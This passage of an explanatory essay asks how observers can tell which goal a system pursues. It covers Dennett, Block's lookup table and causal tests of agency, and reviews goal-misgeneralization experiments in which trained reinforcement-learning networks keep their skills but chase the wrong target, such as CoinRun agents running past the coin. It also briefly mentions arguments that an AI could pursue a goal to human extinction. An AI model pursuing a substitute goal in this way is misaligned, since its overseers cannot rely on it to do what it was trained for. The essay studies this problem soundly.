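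If the mouse follows the cheese in only three of the five mazes, the cheese hypothesis scores −4.92 and the corner hypothesis −7.12, so the odds favor the cheese hypothesis by 9 to 1. But a coin flip scores −3.47, which is better than either. An observer who reported only the odds between the two goals would recommend a hypothesis that predicts worse than guessing.

### Overfitted goals and idle goals

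Testing under new conditions eliminates goals that fit the old behaviour too closely, but not idle goals, such as the lectern's desire to stay wherever anyone puts it. Only comparison with a goal-free baseline eliminates those. A goal can pass or fail each test independently, so there are four possible combinations of results.

| Ascribed goal | Improves on a goal-free description of the old behaviour? | Predicts behaviour in novel conditions? |
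|---|---|---|
| The chess computer wants to win | Yes | Yes |
| The mouse wants to reach the corner | Yes | No |
| The lectern wants to stay wherever anyone puts it | No | Yes |
| The lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world | No | No |

If an opponent plays an opening that the chess computer has never faced, looking for the good moves will still narrow down the computer's possible replies, which no short rule about how the pieces move will do. The corner hypothesis described the old behaviour reasonably well, since it covered routes through ten mazes that had no sequence of turns in common, but it failed once the cheese moved.

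The baseline needs testing in the new conditions too. If a mouse has always run through the same maze, "it wants the cheese" and "second right, then left" may predict its path equally well. If the experimenter rearranges the walls, the list of turns becomes useless, and the goal may gain an advantage. A goal can also lose its advantage. For the triangle that circled a block of four squares, a desire to be on those squares was at first a slightly better predictor than the rule "turn right". An observer could test whether that advantage lasts by putting the triangle down somewhere else in open space. The goal implies that it will head back to its four squares, while the rule implies that it will start circling where it is.

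### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on neural networks. They trained each network by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a system for success and adjusts it to earn more reward. They used computer-generated video-game levels, usually 100,000 of them, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a few routes. In training, the rewarded goal always went together with some other feature, and the tests then separated the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the training situation goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

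In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the character usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well. They called this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

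The researchers repeated the test with other pairs of goals. A network controlling a mouse had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of its mazes, and it went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another network had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. A third network earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

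The coin experiment itself left unclear whether a character that runs to the end of the level has the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall. There was some reason to suspect the wall, because the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the character was beside it. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The procedure works best when, as here, two goals are named and tested in a new situation where they predict different behavior.

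These results also count against assuming that a network's goal is whatever its designers trained it to do. The designers rewarded getting the coin, and that goal fitted all the successful behaviour in training, but an observer who relied on it would have predicted the new behaviour badly.

The character in CoinRun may not have a goal at all. "Keep going right and jump over things" is close to a goal-free rule, and it would predict the walk through the wall just as well. The mouse in the maze is a better candidate for having a goal, because the route to the corner is different in every maze. Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization using the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues, requiring the behaviour to be more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. But they computed these mixtures only for paths they had constructed themselves in a 20-by-20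 grid, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. Nobody compared the trained networks with devices in this way.

Their definition also requires the system to earn a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never say how low. An engineer needs to know the threshold, but an observer doesn't need it to work out which goal the system pursues, because the reward measures only success at the designers' goal.

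### Finding the cases that matter

Not every new situation separates two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the substitute goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one, and distinguishing otherwise. A maze is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, or if it is on the only path there, because a mouse heading for the corner will run into it. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidental contact by calculating how often a character would miss an invisible coin. Their network missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it was not completely indifferent to it.

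Training can include a small proportion of distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the network's behaviour in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the proportion from 0.001% to 10%, using three games of their own. With ordinary training, networks in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a mouse had to choose between cheese and a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

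They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and one level in a hundred distinguishes the intended goal from the substitute, a network that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave the network unchanged.

An observer who looks only at average success has the same problem. If a mouse heads for the corner in 1,000 mazes and the cheese is elsewhere in ten of them, it still gets the cheese at least 99% of the time. But those ten mazes are decisive for an observer who has written down both hypotheses and scored their predictions. With an assumed competence of 0.9, the ten mazes favour the corner hypothesis by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one.

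The observer still has to find the distinguishing cases, and may not have thought of the right rival goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained networks against an adversary, a procedure that searches for levels where the network does much worse than the best possible player. If the network is pursuing the wrong goal, these will tend to be distinguishing levels, even if nobody knows what the wrong goal is. In the cheese-and-corner game, every version of this method worked well when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest adversary, which could calculate the best possible result exactly, succeeded in every game at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels they tested. When the adversary had to estimate the best result from experience, its estimate could be wrong, and in the game with keys one version did worse than ordinary training.

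If a policy is readable, reading it can also suggest a case that would test the ascribed goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a system trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner. Its policy was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and reading the tree showed that the system had not learned to find the goal in general. Tests with randomly placed goals could then check this.

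### Predicting preferences from training

Langosco and colleagues tested a few networks with a few changes each. In a much larger test, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve had one such goal, and the others had two in succession. Each network then ran through mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that were absent from every network's training.

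Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network, as chess federations rate players. The difference between two scores determines how often the network should choose one object over the other. If one object scores a point higher, for example, the network should choose it 73% of the time. This is a demanding hypothesis, because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs. If a network favours a red cross over a blue ring and a blue ring over a black diamond, the hypothesis implies that it favours the cross over the diamond more strongly than it favours the first object in either of those pairs. Training did not require this, since each maze had contained only one object.

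The scores were fitted to three quarters of the data. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. That is impressive, but the conditions were only moderately novel, because the objects in a held-out pair had usually appeared in many of the pairs used for fitting.

In their other, harder test, they tried to predict a network's preferences from its training history alone, before seeing it choose anything. Their model gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training would change these values. Rewarding a network for reaching red crosses raises the values of "red" and "cross", though some features gain value faster than others. The second stage of training starts from the values produced by the first. The model has 57 parameters, which are the same for all 298 networks in an enlarged set. When Brown and Young fitted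 these parameters only to networks with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of networks with two. It also did better than a version in which only the last goal mattered.

These preferences were not fitted after the fact, since the model assigns them to a network whose choices it has never used. But Brown and Young compared their model with random guessing and with other models of preference, not with a goal-free mechanism. They therefore answered the objection that the preferences are tailored to the behavior, but not the objection that they are redundant. They also tested only one kind of network on one kind of task.

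Even a well-tested generalisation may not hold for another laboratory's networks. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in the similar mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the network preferred colour to shape, choosing the yellow gem over the red line.

### False beliefs and lost abilities

Suppose the mouse goes to the empty corner in all five new mazes. The cheese hypothesis has failed. But it consisted of a goal, a set of beliefs and a level of competence, and we cannot tell from the failure which of these was wrong. The mouse may want the corner. It may want the cheese and believe it is still there. Or it may have lost its sense of smell and be following an old routine.

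An agent's beliefs can make its behaviour hard to predict even when the observer knows its goal for certain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of having as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how patients respond to each. The first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Among the two in five patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, the first works for half and the second for all. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at that level.

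The system will not necessarily choose the second treatment, even though one might expect it to, because the other three patients in five have never had that blood pressure and their response to it is unknown. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would now work for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while in the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. The two models lead to opposite choices, and we cannot tell from the system's past behaviour which one it uses.

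They prove that an observer can sometimes do better than this. If the new condition was already common in the original environment, past behaviour may rule out some choices, and watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if something in the environment has changed and nobody has any idea how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. These results assume that the system is competent and that the observer can measure its goal. If the goal could be anything, past behaviour again rules out no choices.

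The further the test conditions are from the original ones, the more a prediction depends on ascribed beliefs that the observer has had no chance to check. A good test therefore changes only what distinguishes the two goals, and it lets the system detect the change. If the mouse cannot see or smell the cheese until the mouse gets there, then by Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs it ought to think that the cheese is in the usual place. Both hypotheses then predict that the mouse will go to the corner, so the test does not distinguish them.

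Lost ability is easier to check, because the experimenter can add mazes in which the goals agree. If the walls are new but the cheese is in the corner, a competent mouse should get there whether it wants the cheese or the corner. If it gets lost in these mazes too, its failure to follow the cheese elsewhere is weak evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues constructed paths that illustrate the difference. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place had a loss of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so it clearly looked goal-directed. A path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had losses of 72 and 69, and the probability that it came from an agent was only 7%. That doesn't prove that the wanderer wants nothing, since a lost animal that badly wants to get home may wander in the same way.

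*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. It considers a system that plans by using one component to predict the effects of its actions and another to evaluate them. Better predictions should fix failures caused by a poor understanding of the world, but they may worsen failures caused by the evaluations, because the system will pursue the wrong thing more skilfully. An experimenter can test the mouse this way by letting it see the cheese through a wire screen before it starts. The mouse should then change its route if it was merely misinformed, but not if it wants the corner.

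### When rescuing a goal becomes ad hoc

The special explanation that Dennett required for a false belief is a history of mainly true beliefs. A man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and is sitting a yard away. The mouse's false belief about the corner meets this requirement, since it found cheese there ten times. Dennett's example of an excuse that does not meet it is a man who says he didn't know the gun was loaded, although he watched someone load it. No one would believe him without an extraordinary story.

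The rescue must also imply something new that could turn out false, because an ingenious observer can usually invent a plausible history. If the mouse ignored the cheese because it had a cold, it should be bad at finding other food by smell that day and should follow the cheese again when it recovers. An observer who mentions the cold, declines to examine the mouse and finds another excuse the next week is protecting the goal from evidence. The rescue is then ad hoc, because it only explains away a failure that has already happened.

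The excuse can be scored by its probability, as Orseau and colleagues did for changes of goal. Suppose that one mouse in twenty has a cold on any given day, and that a mouse with a cold chooses at random. The excuse then lowers the score by ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the five choices lower it by another 3.5. This gives the rescued hypothesis a score of −6.5, up from −11.5 without the excuse. The corner hypothesis scores −0.5 on the same choices, so it is still ahead by about 380 to 1. The observer should therefore look for signs of a cold before believing the mouse has one. If a thermometer and a runny nose confirm the cold, the 3.0-nat deduction no longer applies, but the five choices are then useless as evidence about the mouse's goal.

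The same standard applies to someone who revises the goal itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Neither goal alone predicts these results well. An observer who had said in advance that the network wanted cheese and would get it nine times in ten would have averaged a log score of −0.73, slightly worse than if they had given each outcome even odds.

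Mini and colleagues proposed that the network pursues the cheese in some circumstances and the corner in others. This hypothesis would fit any behavior if the circumstances were left open, but they specified them using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the junction to the cheese, measured both along the path and in a straight line. They fitted the weights of these three distances on four fifths of the mazes and correctly predicted 82.4% of the network's choices in the rest. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even between mazes with equally long paths, as if nearby cheese attracted the network through the walls. The revised hypothesis is more complicated than either of the goals it replaced, but it improved accuracy by eleven percentage points on mazes not used to fit it.

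## Whether prediction needs a goal-pursuing mechanism behind it

An observer can never test a system in every possible maze. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion under *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay that summarises and defends Dennett's view. If being an agent just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, we can check that a system has been predictable so far, but we still need a reason to expect it to remain so in circumstances unlike any we have observed. Shah was thinking of arguments that an AI system might pursue a goal until it caused human extinction, which nobody has watched a system do. He thought these arguments needed other support, such as details of how the system works inside.

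A defender could add success in new circumstances to the definition of an agent. But then we would need a reason to expect that success before calling a system an agent, and the definition doesn't provide one.

### What a versatile system must contain

In the later part of *True Believers*, Dennett accepted that his criterion seems shallow, since it mentions only behaviour, but he argued that it puts a "severe constraint" on the internal constitution of anything that meets it. A simple thermostat fits many environments, but if we held fixed the internal state of the improved one he imagined, with its extra senses and knowledge, it would work properly only in very specific surroundings. If we let its state vary and put it somewhere new, its senses would register the difference and move it into a state that suits the new place. Dennett thought that people mean this close two-way fit between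 internal state and surroundings when they say that an organism contains a representation of its environment.

A mouse that finds the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it must contain something that varies with the cheese's location, or it could not turn the right way. Being able to predict a system across many situations is therefore evidence about what is inside it, and gives some reason to expect the predictions to keep succeeding under changes that the system can detect and is organised to handle. It gives no such reason for changes the system can't detect. Dennett borrowed an example of such a change from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people call water has a different chemical composition. Someone moved there overnight would stay in the same internal state and carry on as before.

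Dennett did not make inner representations a condition of having beliefs. On his account, we first discover that the intentional stance works on something, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, based on their role in guiding its behaviour. He had no doubt that there is a pattern in human behaviour, but he treated it as a further question whether a similar pattern in the brain produces it, with a separate state for each belief and parts that correspond to words.

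Dennett took that possibility seriously because of combinatorial explosion. Adding ten percent more inputs, or ten percent more words to recognise, tends to make a design many times more complicated. Yet the brain is finite, compact and fast, and it keeps learning. He concluded that it must use some economical system of representation, and human language is the only model of one we have. He recommended pursuing the idea but warned against treating it as inevitable, since every version proposed so far had also run into combinatorial explosion.

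### A machine that looks everything up

In the same year, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that behaves well without any such economy. A judge types a remark. The machine searches its memory for recorded conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on for an hour. A large team has already written every sensible conversation that fits into the hour, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster and that any wit in its replies came from the programmers.

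Block extended the idea to a robot. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures can reach it in a given time, and programmers could in principle choose a movement for each. The extension matters because a machine that only converses is easy to dismiss. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, imagined someone who has acquired only the disposition to assert that snow is white. This person can't tell snow from bubble gum, so Dennett denied that they believe snow is white. Block's talking machine has the same limitation, but his robot does not.

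A smaller table is easier to examine. Suppose that a game lasts 20 steps and that the player receives one of ten possible inputs at each. There are 10²⁰ complete sequences of inputs. The right response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the table needs an entry for every partial sequence too:

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries

At one byte per entry, this would fill about 110 million terabytes. Writing a billion entries a second would take about 3,500 years. Each further step multiplies the size by ten, so a game of 50 steps would need roughly as many entries as the Earth has atoms.

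Block's own machine is far larger. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a version that stores only one reply to each remark. The number of conversations then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences and falls to 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

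Suppose experts have filled the 20-step table with good moves. An observer who assumes the table is trying to win will predict its moves much better than chance. This assumption also predicts better than the obvious goal-free description, "it prints the stored entry", which predicts nothing without the 10²⁰ entries. The table passes the test on held-out data too, because its moves will be good even in sequences that nobody has ever played. It fails only if the game reaches a twenty-first step or an eleventh kind of input arrives, because it has no entry for either.

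Successful prediction, even on new data, therefore doesn't guarantee that a system works out its actions from a goal. Block needed such a machine only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. Dennett's account of true believers is also a definition, and the robot would count as a true believer under it.

However, whether anyone could build the table matters to an observer who treats predictions as evidence. A table with just over a trillion entries could cover every sequence of up to twelve steps, but any moves after that would be guesses. If an observer chose a 20-step sequence at random, the table's play would probably get worse at the thirteenth step. Success on long, randomly chosen sequences is therefore strong evidence against a table. Small domains don't provide such strong evidence, because a table can cover them completely. Noughts and crosses, for example,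 has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, board arrangements, and a table of that size would fit on any phone. Someone can predict a perfect player of that game from the goal of not losing and still have almost no idea what is inside it.

Even if a table is ruled out, other mechanisms remain. Block mentioned a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggested that a modest table combined with tricks of this kind might do as well as most people, who get bored in long conversations and lose track of what was said.

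### A body with its controller elsewhere

Christopher Peacocke, who objected to Bennett's unity condition, also imagined a human-looking body with no brain, which a distant controller moves by radio. If the controller is a lookup table, this is Block's robot with its memory stored elsewhere, but the case is different if the controller works out what to do as a person would. Block made a similar contrast between his machine and a two-way radio. The radio gives sensible replies because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never hear them.

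A body under such a controller passes every test that the controller would pass, and is not limited to twenty steps. Block described a chess player, Jones, who has the same advantage. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. An observer who looks for the best move will predict Jones well in any opening, including one that nobody has played before.

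In both cases the observer is right that the moves serve a goal but wrong about whose goal. An observer could discover the mistake by interfering with the connection. Someone who thinks the body itself wants to get home will expect it to keep walking through a tunnel that blocks radio signals, but it will collapse. Similarly, if one grandmaster leaves, Jones has no more moves to copy.

The table is similar, except that the people who wrote it finished their work before the game began. They chose each entry to help it win. In both cases, ascribing the goal of winning predicts new sequences well because somebody chose the moves in order to win. So neither the table nor the body revives the objection about goals fitted after the fact. They do undermine the further claim that the system we predict is itself the optimizer.

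### Dennett's replies

Dennett's passage on combinatorial explosion in *True Believers* suggests an answer to Block's machine, though he does not mention it there. No finite, fast device could do what people do just by looking up stored responses, so anything as predictable as a person must work in some other way.

Block anticipated the reply that an intelligent system must also avoid exponential growth. He answered that this condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes that more than behaviour matters. He also thought it would classify some cases wrongly. A compact lookup table might qualify if a system need only postpone exponential growth for long enough, while human beings might not qualify if a system must avoid it altogether, since our brains may only postpone it.

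Dennett can avoid most of this if he treats the inner constraint as a discovery about predictable systems and not as part of the definition of belief. He must then accept that the table has beliefs in any world where such a table could exist. That seems a minor concession if we want to know what is inside an actual animal or machine, but a major one if we want to know what the word "belief" means.

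Block's other example is a computer that simulates every particle in someone's body and moves a robot accordingly. It only has to keep solving the same equations, so it might run for years without a combinatorial explosion. Block thought this machine would not be intelligent either. His case is weaker here than with the lookup table, because something in the simulation changes with the surroundings just as the person's own state would, as Dennett's argument about versatile systems requires.

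In 1993 Dennett also rejected the label "behaviourist". His slogan was "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything", and he included what happens in the brain. He can therefore agree that a table and a person differ, since anyone who opened them up would see it. He rejected differences that no investigation could reveal. He compared them to the supposed difference between magnets and "zagnets", imaginary objects that behave exactly like magnets and are physically indistinguishable from them, but supposedly aren't really magnets.

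Dennett also did not require rational behaviour to come about in any particular way. He wrote that if a design process has wired a mechanism up rationally, the mechanism will do the rational thing without first working out what its situation means and composing a plan. On that view, the table does not need to reason because its designers already did. This makes it hard for Dennett to exclude the table on principle, and his case against it rests mainly on its size.

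### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This criterion relies on neither predictability nor a particular inner mechanism. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

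They raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. First, it considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. Second, if a system makes only one choice between two options, a single bit already describes its behaviour, and no goal can shorten that description.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of some ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

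0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The mouse has a lower chance of getting the cheese if it goes left, 0.30, than if it goes right. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will one that likes the right-hand square or one that turns right out of habit. An experimenter can tell these mice apart by changing the set-up.

1. Run the original set-up many times, until the mouse's behaviour settles down. All three mice choose right.
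2. Move the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and run enough trials for the mouse to learn this. Choosing left now gives a 0.70 chance of cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese switches.
3. Put the cheese back and change the ice, so that the mouse ends up on the side it did not choose 75% of the time. Choosing left gives 0.70 again, because the mouse usually slides to the right.
4. Keep the new ice, but give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

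| Hypothesis | Cheese moves to the left | Ice reverses the choice | Ice reverses the choice and position no longer affects the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right out of habit | Right | Right | Right |
| Likes the right-hand square | Right | Left | Left |
| Wants the cheese | Left | Left | No reason to switch |

The ice test shows whether a system's policy changes once the system has had a chance to discover that its actions have new effects, whereas a test on held-out data shows how an existing policy works in new situations. Suppose another mouse has a fixed policy of moving toward the smell of cheese. In a series of new mazes, it will follow the cheese to each new place, as the cheese hypothesis predicts. On the reversed ice, it will still step toward the smell and will slide away from the cheese three times in four, however many trials it has.

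That chance to learn is essential. If the ice reverses in only one trial, even a mouse that strongly wants cheese will choose as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between changes that a system can take into account when it chooses a policy and changes that come afterwards. Their proof that the method correctly identifies every agent assumes that agents always choose the best available policy. Real animals may fail to adapt because they learn slowly, and an observer could easily mistakenly conclude that they lack the goal. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

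A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Most neural networks trained by reward, such as those that Langosco and colleagues tested, also fail alone but pass together with their training process. A network keeps its policy once training has ended, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On this view, Block's table should be assessed together with the people who wrote it, because they would have written different entries if the rules of the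 game had been different.

The result depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a critic tries to predict the reward accurately and an actor chooses actions by following the critic's advice. A detailed diagram shows two agents with different aims, while a coarser one shows a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Both diagrams are accurate, but someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward. The observer must choose the boundary with the same care in Peacocke's case of a body and its controller.

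The causal criterion doesn't always rule out a table, however. Suppose the 20-step game consists of repeated choices on the ice, and the table's designers foresaw that the ice might reverse. After several surprising slips, the stored response will be to switch sides, as a learning mouse would. An observer who treats the table as a single policy covering all twenty steps will say that nothing has changed, while one who treats each choice as a separate trial will see the system adapt. Only a change the designers did not foresee would settle whether the system adapts. Block designed his machine to match what an intelligent being would do under any other inputs, so testing responses to other inputs cannot exclude it, even in principle.

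### What "genuine" should mean

Block and Shah give different reasons for requiring a certain kind of mechanism. Block argues that performance can mislead us, as Jones's chess does, and that we correct our judgment when we learn how Jones produces his moves. His requirement excludes only certain kinds of process, and he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. But he admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing intelligence needs, so he gives a clear case without it and no general test.

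Shah's reason is practical. Someone who has only watched the table win a thousand games has no reason to expect it to fail at the twenty-first step, but someone who knows how it works can predict the failure exactly. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* holds that agency is primarily a matter of behaviour, but it grants that understanding the mechanism seems to be the best way to predict how a system will respond to new kinds of input.

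One objection to requiring a goal-pursuing mechanism is that we must be able to recognise one. In 1993 Dennett considered a proposal to settle what people believe by finding sentences written in "belief boxes" in their heads. He replied that we would first have to show that a box held beliefs and not just memorised sentences, which would again involve asking whether its contents made the person's behaviour rational.

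Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a similar argument about attempts to find beliefs and desires in the internal states of language models. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Whether she believes it or only accepts it, something in her head represents the client as innocent, fits with her other assumptions and guides what she says in court. To tell which it is, we have to vary the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. If she would not trust the client with her savings after the trial, that suggests she only accepted the client's innocence. Friedman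 and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a language model's internal states may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether it has desires.

This is a good argument against replacing behavioural tests with inspection, but it doesn't show that behavioural tests are enough. An observer couldn't label the barrister's internal state without knowing how she acts in different settings, but also couldn't distinguish a complete table from a thinking player by watching twenty steps. Robust prediction is enough to reject a gerrymandered target, whatever the mechanism. To establish that the goal belongs to the system under observation, or that the system will keep pursuing it outside the range of the tests, an observer also needs some knowledge of the mechanism or of the process that produced it.

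## Different goals that predict equally well

Even if a goal named in advance has predicted behaviour better than a goal-free baseline, and has also predicted behaviour in new conditions, another goal might have passed the same tests. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures how much people's behaviour reveals about their goals, distinguishes two reasons for this. Two goals may have led to the same behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour in other situations, or they may lead to the same behaviour in every situation. More tests can help only in the first case. If a hundred equally likely goals produce just two kinds of behaviour, with fifty goals for each, the observer needs 6.6 bits of information to identify the goal, but perfect observation of behaviour provides only one bit.

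### Ella's two interpreters

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett brought back Jones and Brown, the men who bet on dots, and had them predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Each ascribes beliefs and desires to her, such as the belief that she should get her queen out early in a game of chess. Their interpretations are broadly similar but differ in some details. The men usually make the same prediction, and when both are wrong they attribute the error to noise. When they disagree, each wins some bets and loses others, with no pattern in the wins that either could use to improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

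Dennett thought that if Ella killed herself, it would not follow that Brown had understood her better than Jones. Jones could treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There would be evidence in Brown's favour in her last moments, but to use it the men would have to drop to the design or physical stance and follow details that both had agreed to ignore. Dennett concluded that two interpretations could disagree about crucial cases and both be compact and reliable in the long run, with no deeper fact to make one of them the true account of Ella's beliefs. He still thought that an interpretation could be refuted, for example if its defender had to explain that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil because of a fantasy, and then had to explain the fantasy by something else.

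Suppose the two men predict the same 100 choices between two options, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to the option he expects. They disagree on ten choices and each is right about five of them, so their total scores are equal. On those ten choices each man has a log score of −12.0 nats. A third observer who listened to both men and gave even odds whenever they disagreed would score −6.9, beating each of them by 5.1 nats. The predictive leverage in this case comes entirely from what the two interpretations share.

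Dennett pointed out that real choices often have more than two options, which helps his case. If Ella chooses from a menu of twenty dishes and one or the other of the two men is right each time, each man is right half the time, while a random guess would be right one time in twenty. Both interpretations then have predictive leverage even where they conflict, although the third observer would still do better than either man. The scoring also gives the bet on Ella's suicide, one of a hundred, no more weight than the bet on the steak, though anyone in a position to help her would weigh them differently.

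### Two thermometers

The philosopher Donald Davidson was less troubled by rival interpretations. He and Dennett both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two manuals for translating a language could fit all the evidence equally well, with no fact to make one of them correct. Davidson compared such manuals to temperature scales. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed. Forecasters who use different scales can still agree about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live.

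Some differences between goals are like a change of scale. If an observer doubles all the mouse's utilities and adds five to each, the mouse still prefers the same outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set this kind of ambiguity aside as unproblematic in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Other differences resemble a change of scale only while the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a mouse in a hall can press a lever to open a larder that contains cheese. Pressing takes effort, which the mouse values at -1. One observer says the mouse values the cheese at 10. Another says it values pressing the lever at 9, after subtracting the effort, and that it doesn't enjoy cheese but loses 10 if it leaves any uneaten.

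| What the mouse does | Total if it values cheese | Total if it values pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't press | 0 | 0 |
| Presses and eats the cheese | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Presses and leaves the cheese | −1 + 0 = −1 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

The totals are the same in every row, so the observers will always make the same predictions about this hall. But if someone connects the lever to an empty cupboard and the mouse learns this, a mouse that values cheese will stop pressing, because each press now loses it 1 and gains it nothing. A mouse that values pressing will carry on, because it still gets 9 each time.

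The second observer's rewards follow a general recipe:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

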